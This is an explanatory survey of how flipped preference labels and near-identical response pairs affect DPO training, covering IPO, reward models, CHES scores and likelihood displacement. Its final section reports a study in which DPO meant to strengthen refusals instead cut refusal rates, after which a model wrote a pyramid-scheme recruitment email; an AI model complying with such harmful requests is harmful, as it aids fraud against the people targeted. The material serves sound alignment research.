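*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model minimising the DPO loss on such data learns this observed preference instead of the true one. If *p* = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the observed preference is 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.74. The best margin is the log-odds, so it falls from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05.

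Flipping labels at rate ε multiplies the preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε, which is 0.6 in this example. This factor is positive when ε is below one half, so the preference becomes weaker but the order of the two responses stays the same. The table continues the example for a model that can give only A or B, starts with equal probabilities for both, and trains with β = 0.5.

| Flip rate | Observed preference for A | Best margin | Trained model gives A |
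|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 98.8% |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 95.4% |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 89.0% |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 79.0% |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 65.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50.0% |

The first ten points of flips lower the model's probability of giving A by about 3 points, and the last ten lower it by about 16. Flips have less effect on strong preferences, because dividing the margin by β turns a strong preference into near certainty. With β = 0.1, the model would still give A 96% of the time at a flip rate of 40%. The effect is larger for milder preferences. If only 60% of people prefer A, the model with the same β gives A 98% of the time without flips, 92% with 20% flips and 69% with 40%.

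Flips also narrow the difference between strong and mild preferences. At a flip rate of 20%, no observed preference can exceed 80%, so no best margin can exceed 1.39. The margin falls from 4.60 to 1.35 for a 99% preference, and from 0.41 to 0.24 for a 60% preference. A smaller β would make the model act more strongly on both preferences, but it wouldn't restore the ratio between the two margins.

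The formula treats each pair separately, but the margins it gives for pairs that share responses can conflict. If 90% of people prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, Bradley–Terry implies that 98.8% prefer A to C, because reward gaps add up. When 20% of labels are flipped, the best margins for A over B, B over C and A over C are 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34. Gaps in implicit reward also have to add up, which would require a margin of 2.09 between A and C, so no model can match all three. Even with unlimited data, DPO can only reach a compromise between them.

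### With one label per pair

Most datasets have a single label for each pair, so the observed preference is always 100% one way or the other, and the log-odds are infinite. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows that minimising the DPO loss on such data drives every pair's margin towards infinity, for any β above zero. This result assumes that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model can adjust the probability of each response separately. A larger β can slow the growth but doesn't change the limit. A flipped label has the same effect as a correct one, except that the margin grows in favour of the worse response.

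Fisch and colleagues argue that their assumptions are more realistic than they look, because a language model has billions of parameters and a dataset has only one or a few labels per pair. A few extra labels per pair don't remove the problem. If 80% of people prefer A, three annotators will all choose A about half the time, and the loss for that pair again has no minimum.

In practice, the margins grow more and more slowly, so training stops while they are still finite. If a pair's margin grows at a rate proportional to its gradient weight, reaching a margin of 5 takes about 18 times as long as reaching a margin of 2.

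Pairs also affect one another, because they all change the same parameters. Suppose there are five calendar questions like the one about the noon meeting, each with a correct and an incorrect time, and one of the five labels is flipped. If the model can't tell the pairs apart, it has a single margin for all of them, and the best value is ln(4) ≈ 1.39. The unlimited-data formula gives the same value when everyone shares the preference and 20% of labels are flipped. If the model can tell the pairs apart, it can fit all five labels, favouring the correct time in four cases and the incorrect time in the fifth.

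Real training falls between these two cases. A flipped label does limited harm while the model is learning what similar pairs have in common, but more once the model starts to memorise individual pairs, which becomes more likely with more passes through the data.

### IPO and the missing limit

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) traces the single-label problem to the log-odds. It shows that, if Bradley–Terry holds, DPO in effect maximises the expected log-odds of winning a comparison, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds have no upper limit, and raising a preference from 98% to 99% adds as much to them as raising it from 50% to 67%. When the observed preference is 100%, the gain is infinite and outweighs any finite penalty. In the paper's example, the true preference is 80%, but there are only a few labels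 and they all happen to agree. The best policy under DPO then never gives the rejected response, however large β is.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the preference probability itself, which can't exceed 1. For single labels, the loss becomes a squared distance from a fixed target. In terms of the margin *m*, and leaving out a constant factor, it is

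$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(m - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right]$$

Under IPO, a correct label pulls the margin to 0.5 and a flipped label pulls it to −0.5, but neither pulls it any further. Suppose there are two responses, the reference model gives them equal probability, and everyone prefers the first. A model trained with DPO ends up giving the first response 100% of the time for every β. A model trained with IPO gives it 62% of the time when β = 1 and 99% when β = 0.1, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, as the penalty is meant to do.

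Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested both losses on small problems with no language model. In one, the policy chose among three actions, and the data had one label for each pair of actions, all consistent with a single ranking. After 18,000 steps, DPO had converged on the top action at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference when the penalty was strong. The result held across ten random seeds and confirms the mathematics, but it doesn't show whether IPO produces better text when some labels are wrong.

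IPO limits how far a wrong label can pull the margin, but it doesn't cancel the label's effect. If one pair has many labels, the best IPO margin is the observed preference minus 0.5. In the example with a 90% preference, flipping 20% of the labels lowers this margin from 0.40 to 0.24. Once the margin for one kind of pair reaches the target of 0.5, correct labels of that kind contribute no gradient, while a flipped label contributes twice as much as at the start of training.

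### Why flipped pairs get the most weight

DPO's gradient weight produces a similar imbalance. Suppose training has reached a margin of 2 in favour of the better response for one kind of pair. A correctly labelled pair of this kind has a weight of σ(−2) = 0.12. A flipped copy has a margin of −2 and a weight of 0.88, more than seven times as much. The ratio between the two weights is *e* to the power of the margin, so the imbalance grows as the model gets better at the task.

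If 20% of these pairs have flipped labels, those labels get 65% of the total weight. At a margin of 1.39, the flipped and correct labels each get half. This is also the best margin under the unlimited-data formula when everyone shares the preference. The margin grows when it is below 1.39, because the correct labels outweigh the flipped ones, and the flipped labels pull it back when it is above. The extra weight on wrong labels therefore causes the shrinkage that the formula describes, rather than adding a separate harm.

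The extra weight on flipped pairs does more damage when each pair has only one label and the model can tell pairs apart. At the start of training, every pair has a weight of one half, so if 20% of the pairs are flipped, they get 20% of the total weight. Late in training, the model has already fitted most of the correct labels, so the flipped ones make up much of what is left to learn. This is a reason to stop training early when labels are unreliable.

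DPO also gives a high weight to correctly labelled pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round, which is useful because the model has most to learn from them. The weight is the same whether the label or the model is wrong. Liang and colleagues, who designed a loss that gives less weight to pairs where the two disagree, accept that DPO's weighting may be useful when the labels are clean. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds that a model that has overfitted wrong labels may also make large updates on ambiguous pairs.

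Liang and colleagues prove that flipped pairs are hard to identify by their high loss when preferences are mild. If 30% of labels are flipped and the preferred response in each pair is truly favoured 60% of the time, the model's predicted probabilities must already be within 4 percentage points of their final values to guarantee that a clean pair has a lower loss than a flipped one. They also trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts and found that flipped and clean pairs had similar losses after one epoch (a full pass through the data) and even more similar losses after two. But the second measurement used the model from the end of the first epoch as the reference, so it reflects only what changed during the second epoch.

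### Experiments with injected errors

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how the harm from wrong labels grows with their number in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it trained T5-Large, an older model with only 770 million parameters. Its design is still useful because the true labels were known. The researchers used a T5 model with 11 billion parameters as the "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth.

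The two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and replying in Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. For each prompt, Gao and colleagues sampled eight responses from the SFT model and grouped them into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with the gold model and introduced errors at rates from 5% to 50%. After DPO training with β = 0.5, they used the gold model to compare the new model's responses with those of the SFT model.

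Raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The win rate fell faster as errors increased, much as in the two-response example. The abstract mentions only the steeper drop, and Liang and colleagues repeat it without saying that it applies to error rates above 40%. This makes DPO seem more sensitive to label errors at ordinary error rates than it was in the experiment.

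With 45% of the labels flipped, the trained model still beat the SFT model more than half the time. At 50%, the labels contain no information about quality, so training on unlimited data would leave the model unchanged, with a win rate of 50%. In practice the win rate fell below 50%, so training on random labels made the model worse, as would be expected if DPO were fitting individual labels. Raising β did not reduce the harm and sometimes made the results worse, which fits the argument that β doesn't change where training ends.

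Liang and colleagues tested larger models, training Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on three datasets with 20% or 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-4 judged the models' responses against those from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, or, for the Reddit summaries (TL;DR), against the dataset's chosen responses. The table gives the win rates for DPO and IPO.

| Model and dataset | DPO, 0% / 20% / 40% flips | IPO, 0% / 20% / 40% flips |
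|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6 / 86.2 / 82.7 | 88.5 / 87.3 / 82.9 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 69.8 / 68.3 / 65.8 | 68.7 / 64.6 / 61.7 |
| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | 63.0 / 56.8 / 49.6 | 62.0 / 57.0 / 45.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 60.5 / 56.2 / 54.0 | 59.8 / 55.4 / 50.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 51.1 / 46.1 / 44.7 | 51.8 / 50.6 / 49.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | 56.8 / 42.4 / 35.2 | 54.2 / 50.8 / 51.6 |

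When 40% of the labels were flipped, DPO lost 4 to 8 points on the two dialogue datasets and 13 to 22 points on summarisation. Liang and colleagues suggest that summarisation suffers more because the quality of a summary is more objective. Between 0% and 40% flips, IPO lost less than DPO in three of the six rows and more in the other three. IPO's finite target may matter less in ordinary training, which stops well before DPO's margins become extreme.

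Training for longer made the flipped labels more harmful. On the Reddit summaries with 20% flips, Mistral's win rate fell from 56.8% after the first epoch of DPO to 48.6% after the third, and Llama's fell from 42.4% to 39.2%. Without injected flips, Llama's win rate rose from 49.0% after the first epoch to 53.6% after the second. The memorisation argument predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from one dataset and win rates judged by GPT-4.

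Even the columns for 0% flips include wrong labels, because the data already contained errors before Liang and colleagues flipped any labels. If a quarter of the original labels are wrong and 20% of all labels are then flipped at random, 35% end up wrong, because some flips correct existing errors. The drop between columns therefore measures only the effect of the additional errors. The first figure in the table also needs care, because Liang and colleagues took it from the published results for another Mistral-based model, Zephyr-7B-β, instead of running DPO themselves.

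Two more recent papers report the same general pattern. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, and found plain DPO highly sensitive to the flips. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a flip depend on the content of the pair, and DPO was again among the methods whose performance fell most. Both papers propose replacements for DPO, as Liang and colleagues did, which gave the researchers a reason to choose settings in which DPO does badly.

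### How well separated the data are

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) offer an explanation for why the same flip rate can do little harm in one dataset and a lot in another. They analyse a model after a limited number of training steps, while its loss is still within a constant factor of its initial value. They argue that this is closer to real fine-tuning than theories in which the loss reaches its minimum.

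The theory uses a simple task with one-token answers, where half of the prompts call for one answer and half for the other. The model represents each prompt as a *d*-dimensional vector, and the vectors for the two groups cluster around different directions. The data are well separated when each cluster is tight and the angle between the two directions is large. Early in training, all pairs have similar weights, so the flipped pairs mostly cancel out some of the correct ones.

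The net signal is then proportional to 1 − 2ε, while the random variation in it shrinks as the number of examples *N* grows. If γ measures how tight the clusters are, the guarantee covers flip rates up to

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

The *O* omits a constant, so the formula doesn't give a usable threshold for a particular dataset. In this range, and if the angle is large enough, the share of new pairs the model ranks wrongly is at most a constant times exp(−*d*γ²/(5(2 + γ))). This bound is very small for a model such as Llama, whose vectors have 4,096 dimensions, unless γ is close to zero.

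When the clusters are loose, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors. By this formula, a 40% flip rate requires nine times as many examples as a 20% rate, and halving γ requires four times as many. Extra data can therefore make up for random flips, but the amount needed rises steeply as the flip rate approaches one half.

Im and Li then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two of Anthropic's persona datasets, which hold statements that a model with a given trait would or would not endorse. They chose these datasets because the labels are cleaner than those in Anthropic-HH. One dataset concerned a desire to remove safety precautions, and the other a willingness to make acausal trades (bargains between agents who can't communicate). The average vectors of the two groups of statements were 5.1 apart in the first dataset and 18.3 apart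 in the second. They raised the flip rate from 0% to 50% in steps of 5 points, trained for two epochs with DPO, IPO and another loss, SLiC, and averaged the results of ten runs.

Accuracy on the better-separated dataset withstood a higher flip rate, whichever loss they used. On the other dataset, it began a roughly linear decline towards 50% at a much lower flip rate. Separation also depends on the model. In the safety dataset, the distance was 3.3 for Llama-3.2-3B and 7.2 for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. In both datasets, the smaller model was the least robust to flipped labels and the instruction-tuned model was the most robust. Im and Li suggest measuring this distance before training to decide whether a dataset needs a loss designed for noisy labels.

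The accuracy measure in these experiments counts a pair as correct whenever its margin is positive. A pair whose margin has fallen from 2.20 to 1.05 still counts as correct, as does one whose margin has fallen to 0.01. The experiments therefore show that DPO can preserve the order of the responses when many labels are flipped, but they don't measure how much weaker the preferences become or whether the model writes worse text.

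### Reward models under the same flips

Reward models have a reputation for tolerating wrong labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) flipped labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters on the altered data. With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy. On UltraFeedback, which Liang and colleagues also used, every model kept at least 93%.

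These percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because a coin toss already gets half the pairs right. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 95% of it means an accuracy of about 67%, but keeping 78.9% means about 55%, little better than chance. Llama2-7B had the lowest figure, on Anthropic-HH. Its chat version kept 92.7%, possibly because its developers had already trained it on part of that dataset.

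As the flip rate rose, the reward models' confidence fell much more clearly than their accuracy, with predicted preference probabilities moving towards 50%. The unlimited-data formula predicts this, because flips weaken the preferences without changing their order, and accuracy depends only on the order. On UltraFeedback, 30% flips also improved calibration, reducing the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies from 0.183 to 0.086, because the models had been overconfident without flips.

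Part of the apparent difference between reward models and DPO may come from what the researchers measured. Shen and colleagues measured whether reward models rank pairs correctly, while Gao and colleagues and Liang and colleagues measured the quality of newly written text. When Im and Li measured DPO's ranking accuracy, they too found that it could withstand many flips on well-separated data.

There is also reason to expect flipped labels to harm DPO more than methods that train a separate reward model. When each pair has a single label, the usual reward-model loss is lowest at an infinite reward gap, so in principle reward models have the same problem as DPO. But Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that developers regularise reward models, so in practice these models underfit the labels and their rewards stay moderate. This keeps the final policy closer to the reference model, and DPO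 has no such protection.

Memorised errors may also matter less in RLHF than in DPO. A reward model that has memorised a wrong label misjudges the two responses in that pair, but reinforcement learning mostly uses its scores for newly written responses. In DPO, fitting the wrong label directly changes how likely the model is to write those two responses. None of these studies trained a policy with both methods on the same flipped labels, so they do not measure how large the difference is.

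### Do random flips resemble human disagreement?

Gao et al. and Liang et al. both justify their experiments by citing noise rates of 20% to 40% in real preference data. Many of these figures measure how often two sets of labels disagree, not how often labels are wrong. For example, 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, differed from the reference labels.

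A random flip is a good model of one kind of error, clicking the wrong button. Such mislabelling seems fairly rare, at least in the sample of Anthropic-HH that Yeh and colleagues examined. Most of the disagreement described in the previous section depends on the content of the pair.

One alternative is to make errors more likely when the two responses are close in quality. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) calls this kind of noise more realistic, but applies it to labels that say which of two preferences is stronger. Gao and colleagues tried two versions. In one, they drew each label from a Bradley–Terry model, with a temperature that controlled the randomness. In the other, they added a random error to each response's score before comparing the scores.

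At the same error rate, both kinds of noise did about as much harm as random flips. This is surprising because confusing two nearly equal responses should do little harm. But near ties alone can't produce a high error rate, because an annotator who guesses on a near tie is wrong only half the time. An error rate of 30% would require guesses on at least 60% of the pairs.

Gao and colleagues tried keeping only the pairs on which the gold model predicted a clear preference. With a threshold of 80%, this improved the results when errors were concentrated on close pairs, even though it discarded more than half of the data. It didn't help against random flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. A real project has no gold model to use as a filter, so the gain in practice would probably be smaller.

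Arbitrary labels on near ties may even be useful. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) compares models trained on Chinese–English translations with and without tied pairs. Standard DPO has to treat one response in each tied pair as chosen, so the labels on these pairs carry little information about quality. A DPO model trained only on clear pairs gave tied pairs a preference probability close to 0 or 1. Adding ties to the training data made the model less overconfident. The average margin on new tied pairs was below 0.4, while clear pairs still averaged more than 2.3.

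Errors that follow a feature of the text can do much more harm than random ones. In an invented dataset, the better response is the shorter one in a third of the pairs. Annotators who are swayed by length mislabel 60% of those pairs and none of the others, so the overall error rate is 20%. For a true preference of 90%, the observed preference in the affected third is 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.42. This reverses the order, and collecting more labels from the same annotators would only make the model fit the reversed preference more closely. The error rate ε therefore has to stay below one half for each kind of pair the model can distinguish, not just on average.

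Im and Li remark that their guarantee would still apply if each example had its own flip rate, with ε set to the average. That is reasonable if the rates are unrelated to the content of the examples, but it would fail in a case like this one. In a simulation in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), plain DPO's relative error was higher than that of the paper's corrected method by 0.25 under random flips and by 0.14 under flips that depended on features of the pair. The second gap may be smaller because feature-dependent flips are less harmful or because the corrected method works less well on them.

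Differences in taste are even less like random flips, but we can't tell the two apart from the labels alone. A real 60–40 split gives DPO the same mix of labels as a 90% preference with a flip rate of 37.5%. Correcting for flips should restore the stronger preference in the second case, but with a real split it would train the model as if nine people in ten shared the majority's taste.

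## What near-identical pairs do to DPO

DPO can make the chosen response less probable even when the labels are correct. When two responses share most of their words, much of the gradient cancels, and the rest can lower the probability of both. The pair about the noon meeting shows how this happens.

### The gradient, one word at a time

A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The gradient that DPO follows is therefore also a sum over tokens. Take "the meeting starts at noon today" as the chosen response and "the meeting starts at nine today" as the rejected one, count each word as one token, and write *s* for the prompt plus the first four words. The gradient of the log-ratio is

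$$\underbrace{\nabla\log\pi(\text{noon}\mid s)-\nabla\log\pi(\text{nine}\mid s)}_{\text{differing word}}\;+\;\underbrace{\nabla\log\pi(\text{today}\mid s,\text{noon})-\nabla\log\pi(\text{today}\mid s,\text{nine})}_{\text{shared word after it}}$$

The first four words are missing because they have the same context in both responses, so their terms cancel exactly. *TAB-PO* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO for structured output, points out that DPO therefore does not directly raise the probabilities of these shared words, even if SFT has left those probabilities low. They can still drift, because all token probabilities depend on the same parameters, but the drift is the same in both responses and does not change the margin.

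The words "noon" and "nine" are alternatives for the same position. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. At this position the gradient raises the logit of "noon", lowers that of "nine" by the same amount, and has no direct effect on any other word's logit.

The word "today" appears in both responses, but in different contexts, so its terms don't cancel. The push on a word's logit has a strength of 1 minus the word's probability. Suppose the model gives "today" a probability of 90% after "noon" and 50% after "nine". The chosen response then pushes "today" up with strength 0.1, and the rejected response pushes it down with strength 0.5. The two contexts are nearly the same, so both pushes act on much the same parameters. Together they make "today" less probable in both responses, although the word is correct in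 both. If the two probabilities were swapped, "today" would become more probable.

A simplified model shows how these effects add up. In this model, only the output layer trains, each position has its own two candidate words, and every shared word after the difference has the same probabilities as "today". The context vectors have length 1, and those at matching positions after the difference have an inner product of 0.9. The differing word raises the chosen response's log-probability at a relative rate of 1 − *p*(noon) + *p*(nine), and each shared word after it lowers the log-probability by 0.07. The table gives the total for different numbers of shared words.

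| Probability of "noon" / "nine" | No shared words after | 1 shared word | 10 shared words | 30 shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 70% | +1.40 | +1.33 | +0.70 | −0.70 |
| 95% / 5% | +0.10 | +0.03 | −0.60 | −2.00 |

With ten shared words, the chosen response first becomes more probable and then less probable, because the push from the differing word fades once the model has learned to prefer "noon". With 30 shared words, it becomes less probable from the start.

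### Why both probabilities can fall

The same reasoning applies to any pair. Write *g_c* and *g_r* for the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. After one small step of DPO on this pair alone, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_c)\propto\|g_c\|^2-\langle g_c,g_r\rangle,\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_r)\propto\langle g_c,g_r\rangle-\|g_r\|^2$$

The chosen response becomes less probable whenever the inner product ⟨*g_c*, *g_r*⟩ exceeds ‖*g_c*‖². If ‖*g_c*‖² is 1, the inner product is 1.5 and ‖*g_r*‖² is 4, the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 0.5 and that of the rejected response falls by 2.5. The gap grows by 2, so the loss decreases. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this link between the two responses gradient entanglement and uses it to explain why their log-probabilities often rise or fall together.

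This is the likelihood displacement described in the first section. Because probabilities add up to one, whatever the two responses lose must go to other responses, and nothing in the loss controls which ones. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven earlier papers that report the problem, and describes it as a tendency for both probabilities to go to zero. (Some solutions of the DPO loss do give chosen responses almost no probability, which is a matter for the section on why DPO can miss the best policy.)

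The chosen response's log-probability can rise before it falls. In an example from *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), it rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected response's log-probability fell throughout. The simplified model gives the same pattern with ten shared words.

### Displacement with one-word responses

Displacement can also occur without shared text. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found it in pairs of single-word responses to prompts that asked whether the model would say a given statement. They first fine-tuned three small models to answer with words such as "Yes", "Sure", "No" or "Never", then trained each with DPO on one prompt for 100 steps, with β = 0.1. They repeated this with ten different prompts and dropped any run in which the loss rose at some step.

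| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen word | Words with a different meaning that rose | Main gains by step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | None notable | "Yes" and its variants |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | "Yes" | Variants of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 99% → 77% | None notable | "Yes" and its variants |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah" | "No" |
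| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | None notable | Variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never" | "Sure" |

The variants are the same words with a leading space or different capitals, which the model treats as separate tokens. A shift from "Yes" to one of its variants does no harm. But in the second row, five steps of training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" by an average of 40 percentage points. In each of the eight stable runs, "Yes" was among the three tokens that gained the most probability.

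However, the rise was brief. By step 25, "Yes" was no longer among the top three gainers, and the biggest gainer was "no" with a leading space. In Gemma-2B, "yes" and "Yeah" were among the top gainers in only one or two of the ten runs. The table also shows the largest fall between any two steps, rather than the change from the start to the end of training. In four of the six rows, the chosen word was on average more probable after 100 steps than before DPO. The experiment shows that DPO can push a model towards the opposite answer, but in these runs it mostly did so early and temporarily.

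Of the models Razin and colleagues trained without the initial fine-tuning, only Gemma-2B moved towards words with a different meaning. With IPO, the loss with a finite target, OLMo-1B again moved from "No" towards "Yes", while the probability of Gemma-2B's chosen words fell by no more than three points. Limiting the margin therefore doesn't rule out displacement.

### Where the probability goes

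Training on "No" over "Never" can raise "Yes" because of how a model represents words. It condenses the prompt into a hidden vector *h*, and each word *z* in its vocabulary has an output vector *W_z*. The inner product of the two is the word's logit. Razin and colleagues treat *h* and the output vectors as the only trainable quantities. For a one-word response, with *p_c* and *p_r* as the probabilities of the chosen and rejected words, their first theorem can be written as

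$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y_c\mid x)\;\propto\;\underbrace{(1-p_c+p_r)\,\|h\|^2}_{\text{output vectors change}}+\underbrace{\langle W_c-\bar W,\;W_c-W_r\rangle}_{\text{hidden vector changes}}$$

Here *W̄* is the average of all output vectors, weighted by the words' current probabilities. The first part is never negative, so adjusting the output vectors alone can't make the chosen word less probable. The second part can be negative. Training moves the hidden vector in the direction *W_c* − *W_r*, away from the rejected word, which raises the score of any word whose output vector points the same way.

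In an invented example, one direction in the model's space runs from negative to positive answers, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives +1, which points towards "Yes". The table shows what happens as the hidden vector moves along this direction and everything else stays fixed.

| Distance moved | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" | Log-ratio of "No" to "Never" |
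|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 5% | 10% | 2.83 |
| 1 | 53% | 1% | 46% | 3.83 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.1% | 86% | 4.83 |

Each move lowers the DPO loss because "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", even as "Yes" becomes more likely than both. In a real model, the output vectors also change and raise the probability of "No" again, which may be part of why the effect was temporary in OLMo-1B.

The theorem supports the idea that similar words cause problems for DPO. When *W_c* and *W_r* are alike, subtracting one from the other cancels what they share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen word. In all six pairs that Razin and colleagues tested, the difference vector had a larger component perpendicular to the chosen word's vector than along it. The imbalance was greatest for Gemma-2B's "No" and "Never", where the perpendicular component was 3.14 and the parallel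 component was 0.16.

The theorem also bears on a dispute about what causes displacement. Razin and colleagues credit Ren and Sutherland (2024) with the hypothesis that pushing down a rejected response squeezes probability into outputs that were already likely. That analysis kept the hidden vector fixed. Razin and colleagues prove that the upward push on the chosen word then always makes up for the squeeze, so squeezing alone can't explain displacement. Their proof covers only one-word responses. In the simplified model of the noon meeting, the hidden vectors are also fixed, but the words shared after the difference still make the whole chosen response less probable.

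Other pairs in the dataset can make displacement worse, for example when this prompt's chosen word is another prompt's rejected response. Razin and colleagues show that pairs which don't contradict each other can also interfere, because training on one prompt shifts the answers to similar prompts towards the first prompt's chosen word.

### The CHES score

For longer responses, the theorem gains terms that compare the hidden vectors at every position in one response with those at every position in the other. Each comparison has a coefficient that depends on the model's predictions. On average, more than 69% of these coefficients were positive across the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues checked. Setting them all to one gives the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

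$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_c,y_r)=\langle H_c,H_r\rangle-\|H_c\|^2=\langle H_c,\;H_r-H_c\rangle$$

*H_c* is the sum of the model's hidden vectors over all positions in the chosen response, and *H_r* is the same sum for the rejected response. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

In the second form of the equation, two identical responses score zero, which is not the maximum. The score is positive when *H_r* extends further than *H_c* in the direction of *H_c*, which often happens when the rejected response is longer. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden vectors were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so extra tokens in the rejected response tend to raise the score. One of that model's ten highest-scoring pairs had a 210-token chosen response and a 425-token rejected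 one. In one of its ten lowest-scoring pairs, a 508-token crab bisque recipe was chosen over a 16-token fragment. A length-normalised version of the score replaces the sums with averages.

CHES leaves out the output vectors, so it misses the cause of displacement in one-word responses. The same hidden vector predicts "No" and "Never", so unless one counts the end-of-text marker, *H_c* and *H_r* are equal and the score is zero. This holds for every pair of one-word responses, including "Yes" over "No", and for any two responses that differ only in their last token.

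### Does a small edit distance predict displacement?

Before CHES, edit distance was the main measure proposed for identifying harmful pairs. According to Razin and colleagues, Pal and colleagues (2024) proposed it and showed in controlled settings that pairs with a small edit distance can cause displacement. Razin and colleagues tested whether this holds in ordinary preference data.

They used 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and up to 9,691 human-labelled pairs from AlpacaFarm. For each of three models, they ranked the pairs by CHES score and took five groups of 512, centred on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles. They trained the model separately on each group for one epoch and measured how the average log-probability of the chosen responses changed. They then repeated the test twice, ranking the pairs first by normalised edit distance and then by the inner product of the two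 responses' last hidden vectors.

On UltraFeedback, the CHES ranking matched the severity of displacement perfectly in every model. The chosen responses' log-probability fell substantially in groups with high scores and rose in groups with low scores. Edit distance didn't predict displacement. When pairs were grouped by edit distance, the chosen responses became more probable in almost every group, including groups of very similar pairs, and the few falls were small. The results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO.

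This is good evidence against using edit distance to screen a general dataset, but weaker evidence about pairs that differ in a token or two. The responses in these datasets are mostly separate answers to the same prompt rather than edited copies. The most similar group contained about a tenth of the UltraFeedback sample, so most of its pairs probably still differed in many places. As with annotator disagreement, edit distance may be a poor signal for independent responses but a better one for edited copies.

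Training also lasted only 16 steps, one epoch over 512 pairs in batches of 32. The gradients of two nearly identical responses cancel in most places, so these pairs may change the model little in 16 steps and much more in a longer run. Finally, edit distance ignores where a difference occurs. In the simplified model, an error in the last word of a long answer causes no displacement, while the same error near the start can cause a lot.

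Length may also explain part of CHES's success. Razin and colleagues used the version without length normalisation in this test, and high-scoring pairs tended to have longer rejected responses. Ranking pairs by length difference alone would have shown how much the hidden vectors add, but they did not test this. A better test for near-identical pairs would start with correct answers, change one token at different positions, and train on each set until it reached the same margin.

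### When training to refuse makes a model comply

The most serious harm in Razin and colleagues' study came from pairs of responses that were close in meaning. The researchers tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. They took 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and trained on 85% of them. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were always preferred to responses that complied. When both responses refused or both complied, a reward model picked the better one.

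Both models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. In one pair, a user asked for an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme. The chosen response said the model couldn't write an email encouraging women to join a pyramid scheme, and the rejected response said it couldn't help with a pyramid scheme. Both ended with the same offer to help with something else.

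One epoch of DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both models' refusal rates fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. After training, Llama wrote the email for the pyramid scheme.

Wrong labels don't explain this. Apart from any mistakes by the judge model, no harmful answer was labelled as better than a refusal, and breaking ties at random gave similar results. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of harmful answers. With pairs of refusals, DPO lowered the probability of both responses and left more for compliance, much as training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" had made "Yes" more likely.

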